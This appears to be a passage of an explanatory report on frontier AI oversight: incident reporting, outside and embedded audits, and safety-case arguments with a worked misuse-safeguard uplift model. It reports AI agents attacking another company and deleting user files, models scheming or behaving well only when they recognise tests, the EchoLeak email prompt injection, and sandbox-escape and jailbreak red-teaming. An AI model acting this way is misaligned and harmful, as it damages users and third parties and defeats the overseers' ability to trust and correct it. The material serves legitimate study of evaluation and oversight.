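The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice specifies how. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article points out that OpenAI had already signed the code when it argued that no clear standard existed. But the article also accepts OpenAI's distinction between the July attack, which harmed another company, and the wiki incident, which had looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

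These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. If the five days had started when the July attack ended, they would have run out before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

Both sets of rules also leave most near misses to the developer's discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the two laws, commits it to determining the root cause, scope and impact of an incident. The company "may" also hold a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and follow up on unfinished actions, whereas this follow-up is standard in aviation.

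### Under-reporting, legal exposure and missing totals

Most public databases of AI incidents rely on the press or on volunteers. The OECD's monitor, for example, collects news articles and labels each event as an incident or a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to an AI-generated note in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), the event counts as an incident because the harm happened. Such entries help show what kinds of harm occur, but they omit the logs that would explain them. The databases also miss events that no journalist has heard of, including nearly all near misses.

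Ezell and colleagues show how little one can conclude from public information. In 2025 researchers discovered EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Outsiders could not tell from the published advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

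Developers hold the missing information but have reasons not to share it. Logs contain personal data and trade secrets, and a frank account of what went wrong may help someone sue. Ezell and colleagues think uncertainty about liability discourages thorough reporting. Protections like aviation's would reduce this fear, but they could also shield a reckless company. One answer is to protect what people tell investigators while leaving the underlying logs available to courts and regulators.

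Even if every incident were reported, the reports wouldn't show whether AI systems were becoming safer unless someone also measured how much people used them. Suppose a database receives 20 reports one year and 60 the next. If use has doubled and companies now report 30% of incidents instead of 10%, there were 200 incidents in both years, and the rate per use has halved. If use and reporting habits haven't changed, the rate has tripled.

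## Audits by outsiders

The retailer has tested, monitored and investigated its refund agent, but its customers, insurers and regulators must rely on the retailer's own account of the results. An outside auditor can check them. The value of this check depends on how much access the auditor has and whether it is free to publish unfavorable findings.

### Models, applications and organisations

A model audit examines what the supplier's AI can do, including whether it will help with a cyberattack. An application audit examines the refund agent as customers use it, with its prompt, tools, filter and clerks. An organisational audit examines how the retailer manages this system, including who can delay a launch and what happens when a clerk reports something odd.

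These audits can produce different results for the same system, as the mixed-up customer notes in March show. An audit of the model would have found nothing wrong. The agent would also have passed an audit of the application in February, because the fault only appeared on 10 March. But an auditor of the organisation could have noticed the gap in the retest rules even then. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes the same comparison for large developers: audits of models give the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, while audits of systems and governance cover more and stay useful for longer.

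*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part that leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might approve a developer's public chatbot without examining an internal version that has far broader permissions. The developer might change a filter the week after the audit. It might protect its public interface well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware, since unexplained use of computing power may point to an undisclosed training run.

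### Checking compliance and judging risk

A compliance audit checks whether the retailer did what its own rules or the law required, while a risk audit checks whether the agent is safe enough. In February the retailer would have passed a compliance audit but failed a risk audit, because it followed its retest rules and those rules had a gap. The same can happen to frontier developers, whose safety frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues graded them. Confirming that a company follows a weak framework is little evidence that its systems are safe.

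Judging risk is harder because there is less to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could show to be true or false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims, which evaluators would verify or falsify in public. This would address Cotra's second objection by requiring developers to make checkable claims, but someone would still have to develop the methods for checking them.

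### An audit from criteria to follow-up

Suppose the retailer hires an auditor for its refund agent. They first agree on the criteria, which are the limit of 1 disclosure in 100,000 conversations, the limits in the hazard log and the retest rules. The auditor should be able to add criteria, since a company that chooses all of them can leave out its weak spots. Next they agree on the scope, which is the British web chat from January to June, including the clerks but not the training of the supplier's model. The report has to state these exclusions, or readers will assume that the auditor looked at everything. They also agree on access to transcripts, the change log, a test copy of the agent and the staff, and on how the auditor can ask for more.

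The auditor then collects evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing the system with independent methods. According to the retailer's records, its classifier caught 190 of 200 planted disclosures last month, or 95%. The auditor can confirm this by repeating the count, but that wouldn't reveal whether the planted disclosures were easy to catch. Suppose the auditor also writes 100 new disclosures and the classifier catches only 81. Its true detection rate on such disclosures is then probably between 72% and 87%, and the retailer has been testing it on easy examples.

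The auditor also draws 60 of the year's 200 changes at random and finds that 3 went live without the required retest. That is 5% of the sample, and the share among all changes is probably between 2% and 14%. It matters that the auditor draws the sample, because the retailer could pick 60 changes it knows were retested, and the result would then not be a fair estimate for all 200.

A useful finding identifies what the retailer needs to fix, as in "three of 60 sampled changes skipped the retest, and one of them affected the order tool," rather than "change management should be strengthened." The auditor then lets the retailer point out factual errors. The retailer might reply that the auditor's 100 disclosures were unrealistically subtle. If the auditor disagrees, it keeps the finding and prints the reply next to it in the report.

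The auditor also has to come back to check the corrections, and should write another 100 disclosures on this second visit, just as a red team needs fresh attacks after a fix. If the retailer refuses access to something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### How access limits the conclusion

An auditor who tests a model only through its public interface can see that it refuses a dangerous request, but not whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. The developer can switch the filter off for the test so that the auditor learns what would happen if it failed. The auditor can also read documents to learn what the company intends to do and interview staff to find out whether the company does it. An auditor with access to the internal systems can check both.

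Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), each giving auditors more access than the one before. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical access | Time and cost | A possible conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through an interface, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
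| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, the full safety case, interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
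| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible, and they thought AAL-4 might eventually be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

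The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is large because an AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the examined systems are representative of the rest. Suppose a developer has 300 internal systems and its monitoring doesn't cover three of them. An auditor who examines 30 at random has a 73% chance of missing all three.

More access doesn't automatically produce better evidence, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

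### Embedded assessments

The obvious way to give auditors access to a company's staff is to let them work in the same building. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' internal activity, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack. An outsider who knew only the percentage could not have known that the gap included such dangerous tests.

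Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle.

The paper focuses on how developers use AI internally and recommends that evaluators examine at least three areas. The first is the monitoring of internal agents, including whether a warning reaches a person in time to prevent harm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. The second is security controls and permissions. Evaluators could instruct a capable model to break out of its isolated environment and see whether it succeeds and whether anyone notices. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tried this. The third is alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. Evaluators would test versions of the model saved during training, because a bad tendency can appear partway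 through and leave no visible trace in the final model.

Outside evaluators need access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, because each source has its own weakness. A document may describe a test that used weak attacks. Employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is in the room, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator can't read. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer that refuses a request should have to explain why.

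An outside assessment can last for a fixed period or continue until the evaluators have answered their questions. A fixed period is easy to plan but may end just as the evaluators find something, while a flexible one makes costs harder to predict. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers often change their models, tools and monitoring. A three-week visit once a year would leave 49 weeks without outside scrutiny.

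The timing of an audit matters mostly where continuous assessment isn't yet possible. A developer that chooses the date may invite evaluators when it expects good results. A regular schedule avoids this but gives staff time to tidy up beforehand. Reviews triggered by an incident or a new capability come at the right time, provided that the developer reports the trigger. Evaluators see normal conditions best on unannounced visits, but they may need vetting and company laptops before they can start. Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of flexible length as an interim approach, with extra reviews after major events.

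The contract for an outside audit should cover access, security, independence and legal protection, including a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Developers also worry that an evaluator's notes could end up in a lawsuit, as an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

Public disclosure can range from nothing to a detailed report. A bare statement that an assessment took place may reassure people without giving them good reason. An exit clause that lets the developer block publication could persuade more companies to take part, but the public would then miss the worst findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.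 The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts, with a timetable.

Evaluators should report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues propose later adding a government agency that evaluators could go to if the board fails to act, though they accept that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

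Other industries have long had outside inspectors working on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently inside banks with assets above $500 billion. These industries also have ways to protect secrets and independence. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to their systems. Certain senior US examiners may not take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it.

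Unlike bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, who have a legal right to enter and whose agencies can punish the firms they inspect, AI evaluators need an invitation and can do little more than publish their findings. In *send them in*, Leicht argues for a permanent outside presence in AI companies on the government's behalf. It would monitor the company rather than particular models, because intervention may be needed long before a release.

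### METR's assessments in early 2026

METR conducted the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. The scope was narrow, but the employee had access to the live system. The engagement was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. METR shared its findings with Anthropic before publishing a partly redacted report, which describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

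METR's other assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and led to its May report. It was much broader, examining what the companies' models could do, how the companies used them internally and how they monitored them. The companies provided non-public information and answered METR's detailed questionnaire. METR could publish without their approval, but it removed some of the supporting context and did not mark each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where evidence is missing.

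### Whether audits change anything

An audit improves safety only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. In 154 of those cases (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that it credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

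The 86% may be higher than the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a problem without announcing it or without mentioning who found it. Outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, so the result is a good argument for requiring public replies.

Compulsory audits can fail too. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In a study released in January 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because the law let employers decide whether their tools were covered. The law also didn't require employers to stop using a tool that did badly in the audit.

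### The dispute over independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the legal scholar Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Much of the argument concerns money, redactions, friendships and qualifications.

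Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

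A company's power to choose and dismiss its auditor probably weakens an audit more than the company's paying for it does. American nuclear and bank regulators recover most of their costs from the firms they oversee, but a firm cannot stop paying because it dislikes an inspector. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the developer. The second condition may be difficult for Accenture to meet, because it earns money by helping companies deploy AI. Brundage and colleagues go further and would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

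Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to others, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

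In an early case, Anthropic gave six METR evaluators employee-like access in October 2026. They studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and reviewed part of its risk report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, and it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore read METR's conclusions but has little means of judging whether another evaluator would have reached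 the same ones.

Friendship between auditors and staff is a subtler threat. Chiodo predicts that auditors who work inside a company will join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This is a problem for Chiodo's own position, because the close contact with staff that creates this risk is also what makes an audit informative. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before they join a developer, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation means that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems afresh. Outside review is less demanding and seems the most practical of the three while experts are scarce.

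Qualified auditors are scarce partly because the work is so varied. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Many qualified people have worked for AI companies, and Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to exclude them all. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes how critics have attacked the outlook of some evaluation organisations because of their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the American board that supervises accounting firms.

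For now, developers choose their own mix of outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised.

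### Law and pledges as of December 2026

Signatories to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, under conditions set out in the code.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit, mainly of whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they write that description themselves.

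California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, does not require an outside audit. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while enabling the government to check their claims. It adds that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

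At the federal level there are only pledges. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards that auditors might check the companies' internal controls against are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

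## Writing the safety case

After the audit, the retailer has test results, attack reports, indicators, incident reports and the auditor's findings. A safety case is an argument from all this evidence about whether the refund agent is safe enough to keep running, which no single item can show alone. Buhl and colleagues distinguish it from a file of relevant information and from a checklist of good practice, because it must include the reasons the information is sufficient. The claim it supports must also describe an outcome and be one that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent discloses customer data in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations", rather than describe a process, such as "we used the latest testing methods".

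### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting. The writer keeps breaking this claim into narrower subclaims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or a log. The context defines a claim's terms and where the claim applies. An assumption is a statement the writer relies on without trying to prove. The reasoning explains why a claim would be true if its subclaims were.

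Writers can easily leave out the reasoning that links evidence to a claim. Suppose the retailer has run 353,000 test conversations and its grader found no disclosure. This result supports the claim about 1 in 100,000 conversations only if the grader would have noticed a disclosure, the test conversations resemble real ones, and the agent treats customers as it treats testers. Putting the result directly under the claim leaves these points out. Somebody could dispute each of them, so each needs its own subclaim and evidence.

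### One fragment in two notations

Long arguments are hard to check in ordinary prose, so engineers usually draw them. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its current form. Here is part of the retailer's case in GSN, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal G1: The agent discloses another customer's data in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations.
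  - Context C1: Version 14 of the agent, used by ordinary customers in the British web chat.
  - Context C2: The retailer's written definition of a disclosure.
  - Strategy S1: Argue from a random sample of expected use.
    - Assumption A1: Disclosures in different test conversations are independent.
    - Justification J1: The rule of three applies to a sample without failures.
    - Goal G2: The grader found no disclosure in 353,000 test conversations.
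      - Solution Sn1: Test report.
    - Goal G3: The grader catches at least 85% of disclosures.
      - Solution Sn2: Results for 200 planted disclosures.
    - Goal G4: The test conversations resemble those that customers will have.
      - Solution Sn3: Record of how the retailer drew the sample.
    - Goal G5: The agent behaves with customers as it does under test.
      - Undeveloped.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a goal is a claim, and it must be written as a complete statement that could be true or false. A strategy describes the reasoning, and a solution only names an item of evidence. Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and to everything below it, but a justification applies only to the choice it explains. A hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet.

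Solid arrowheads show support and hollow arrowheads show context. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. For example, the retailer can't defend G5 by saying that an agent with such a low disclosure rate must be reliable, since G5 is supposed to help establish that rate.

The other common notation, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, comes from the British firm Adelard and uses only the three elements in its name. The retailer's five goals would become claims, its solutions evidence, and the strategy an argument. Definitions and limits of scope go into the text of the claim. CAE diagrams have fewer kinds of symbol to learn, but GSN makes it harder to overlook an assumption. The word "argument" can confuse readers because in CAE it means a single link between claims or between a claim and its evidence, while many writers use it for the whole structure.

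Neither notation guarantees a sound argument. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. GSN is well established in defence. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows which notation works best for frontier AI.

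Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI researchers misuse the notations. They object to a CAE template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Adelard allows a direct link when the reasoning is straightforward, so the objection is too strict as a point about notation. It is fair for this claim, though, because getting from test results to "no risk" takes a great deal of reasoning.

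### Building the argument, and what to do when evidence is missing

The GSN standard recommends working from the top down. The writer states a goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy and records what the strategy depends on. The strategy then produces smaller goals, and the writer repeats these steps until evidence can support each goal directly.

The standard's running example is an industrial press that must be "acceptably safe to operate" in a particular plant. One strategy covers each operating hazard, and another covers compliance with each applicable standard. One hazard is that the drive machinery could trap an operator's hands. To show that the press controls this hazard, the writer claims that a safety cage surrounds the belts and cites an inspection report. A neighbouring claim, that the press stops if someone tampers with the cage, still needs explanation. The argument below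 the top-level claim is supposed to give "acceptably safe" its meaning, so the example doesn't define the phrase at the top.

Writers can also divide a claim by stage. In their example for a frontier model, Feakins and colleagues separate the measures taken during development, at release and afterwards. They want developers to argue from their choices during training as well as from tests.

When evidence for a claim is missing, SCSC advises looking for more and, failing that, weakening the claim until the available evidence supports it. The writer then has to recheck every claim above it. Suppose the agent is less careful in disguised tests than in obvious ones, which puts G5 in doubt. The retailer could limit G1 to conversations that look like tests, but the narrower claim would be useless to its customers. It would do better to change the strategy and argue that the order tool opens only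 the logged-in account, whether or not the agent treats the conversation as a test.

A retailer that ran its tests before planning a safety case can also work from the bottom up. It writes down what each piece of evidence directly shows, then looks for higher-level claims that these findings support. This can make use of useful earlier work, but the writer may be tempted to stop at what the existing evidence proves. Sketching the case while designing the system is safer, because the retailer can still respond to a gap by adding a test or changing the design.

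### Arguing that an AI system is safe

Unlike the retailer, which can argue from a measured failure rate, a frontier developer can't measure the rate of catastrophes. It has to argue from what its model can do, the safeguards that keep it from causing harm, or how the model behaves. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as their systems become more capable.

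An inability argument holds that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone removed every restriction. The refund agent's lack of permission to delete orders is therefore a safeguard, since the underlying model could delete them if it had permission. To make an inability argument, a developer first has experts work out how someone could use the model to cause harm. The experts then design proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could help cause that harm. The developer trains the model on these tasks to bring out whatever ability it has, and shows that it still fails. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) arranges these steps for cyberattacks in CAE form, from risk models through proxy tasks to test results.

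The developer must also show that the experts thought of the strategies real attackers would use, and that the model won't become more capable after release. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompts and surrounding software, and must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

Someone must also decide how much capability is too much, and today that decision rests largely on expert judgement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes experiments in which people attempt harmless proxies for criminal tasks, using either a frontier model or existing public tools. The difference in their success would replace some of the guesswork, though a proxy may still be easier or harder than the real crime.

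Inability arguments fail when the model passes the proxy tasks, or when the developer can no longer rule out that it would. This may already have happened for some risks, since Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for a new model in May 2025. Even where an inability argument still works, it covers only the technology. UK AISI describes the cyberattack template as a proof of concept and says that a full case would also need arguments about matters such as the developer's safety culture and staff training.

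In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could help cause the harm but claims that refusals, filters, account bans and similar measures prevent it. The developer needs evidence from red teams that attackers can't get past these measures with the time, effort and money they would be willing to spend, and evidence that the measures will stay in place. The argument fails if someone steals the model's weights and runs it without filters, and a developer that publishes the weights can hardly use it. A single new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards, can also suddenly undermine the argument.

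A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects developers of sufficiently advanced systems to need this argument, because the other safety case arguments depend on the system's abilities staying below some level. If a model could manipulate the developer's staff, the developer would have to show that such manipulation is inconsistent with the model's learned goals or how it was trained.

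The evidence for this is the hardest to get. A model may behave well in thousands of tests and still fail on a rare input, or behave well only because it recognises the tests. Feakins and colleagues mention work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used additional training to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This large improvement would still leave many failures among millions of uses, and its value depends on the model not recognising the tests. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore propose that developers show that the model isn't faking good behaviour, or find out from its internal activity whether it "knows" that an action is harmful. They thought both would probably take fundamental research advances. A developer that succeeded could eventually cite trustworthy AI advisers' judgements about other systems, which the paper calls deference.

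A developer can also argue that its system is safe by comparing it with the existing alternative. Makers of self-driving cars commonly aim to be at least as safe as a human driver. Lee and colleagues find such comparisons useful where nobody knows the right answer in each case, as when an AI system ranks bids for a government contract. The developer then needs comparable measurements of both systems, and evidence that the old way of working was acceptable. This argument doesn't work if the new system can do something no existing one can, because there is nothing to compare it with.

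The choice of alternative matters a great deal when the alternative is another AI model. OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's earlier one, provides for the case where a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In the text that Stelling and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI promises to remain more protective than that rival. Suppose five models are released in turn, each adding 5 units of expected harm to the total, and each developer may add up to 10 units relative to the previous model. All five pass, and together they add 25 units. If each had instead been compared with a world without such models, the third would have failed, because it brought the total to 15.

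One safety case can combine several of these arguments. A developer might argue that a system is unable to carry out cyberattacks, that safeguards prevent its use for biological weapons, and that its navigation feature compares well with human drivers, as long as the top claim covers all three.

### Templates and patterns

Writers can start a safety case from existing templates and patterns. Lee and colleagues define a template as a whole case laid out for somebody to fill in, and a pattern as a reusable piece of reasoning for one recurring problem. They offer patterns for four such problems: discovering through testing what a model can do, judging risk without known right answers, keeping up with model updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

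A template helps a writer notice missing parts. The retailer's fragment could serve as a template for any claim about a failure rate, and the next team to use it would find a line for evidence that its grader works. But a team can also fill in every line without asking whether the argument suits its system. If a shop has only 20 customers a day, an argument based on sampling expected use would take decades of traffic to check, so the writer should choose a different strategy.

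Whole arguments can also be combined. Habli and colleagues link a case for a general-purpose model to separate arguments about the system built on it and about the ethical trade-offs of using it. The retailer could likewise cite its supplier's case for the model, provided both cases cover the same version and conditions of use.

### A worked case: safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete safeguards argument for an imaginary developer. The developer's AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm by one route, which the paper mostly leaves unspecified. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The top claim is that the assistant with its safeguards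 adds no more than a threshold *T* of expected harm.

The assistant refuses harmful requests, and classifiers check its inputs and outputs. Users have to prove their identity, and the developer bans those who repeatedly make suspicious requests. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and uses them to update its safeguards every 24 hours.

To find out how much effort it takes to get past these measures, experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). It then draws an effort curve for each tester, which plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled.

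Real bans would constantly interrupt the testers, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned. For each of these bans, it adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. Suppose a tester fulfils 20 requests in 40 hours and would have been banned three times. If a new account takes 10 hours to get, the adjusted time is 70 hours. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use, such as buying a stolen identity. The developer then combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the hours tested.

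### The uplift equations

The curves show how much time the safeguards cost an attacker, but not whether that is enough to prevent harm. For that, the developer estimates expected annual harm in three situations: without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with the protected one. In each situation, the harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the average damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone's time budgets. Only *p* differs between the three situations. The *uplift* is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm without any assistant:

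*U* = *R*(protected) − *R*(none)

The red team's results enter through the curve for the protected assistant. If a novice can make *Q* useful requests per day with the unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes an additional *E*(*r*) days. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice then has the same chance of success as an unprotected user had earlier:

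*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

The paper's second equation almost certainly contains a misprint. It calculates the harm without an assistant using the success curve for the unprotected assistant. The paper defines a separate curve for attackers without an assistant, but that curve doesn't appear in any of the equations. The surrounding text describes the calculation correctly.

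### The equations with invented numbers

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. The safeguards triple the time an attacker needs.

| Time budget | Share of attempts | Success without assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
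| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected harm per year | | 13 | 86 | 18 |

Without the assistant, the expected harm is 10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 13. The assistant raises it to 86 without safeguards, an uplift of 73, and to 18 with them, an uplift of 5. If the uplift threshold is 10, the developer may release the assistant only with its safeguards.

With the misprinted equation, the harm without an assistant would be 86 units a year. The unprotected assistant would then appear to add no harm, and the protected one would appear to prevent 68 units a year.

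The correct equations can also produce a negative uplift if the safeguards are very strong. If the safeguards made everything take ten times as long, an attacker with 12 months would get only as far as a user of the unprotected assistant does in five weeks. Their chance of success would be not much above 0.1%, compared with 1% without the assistant. The model assumes that attackers keep using the assistant even when it slows them down, but a sensible attacker would stop using it, so the developer should never set the chance of success with the protected assistant below the chance without it.

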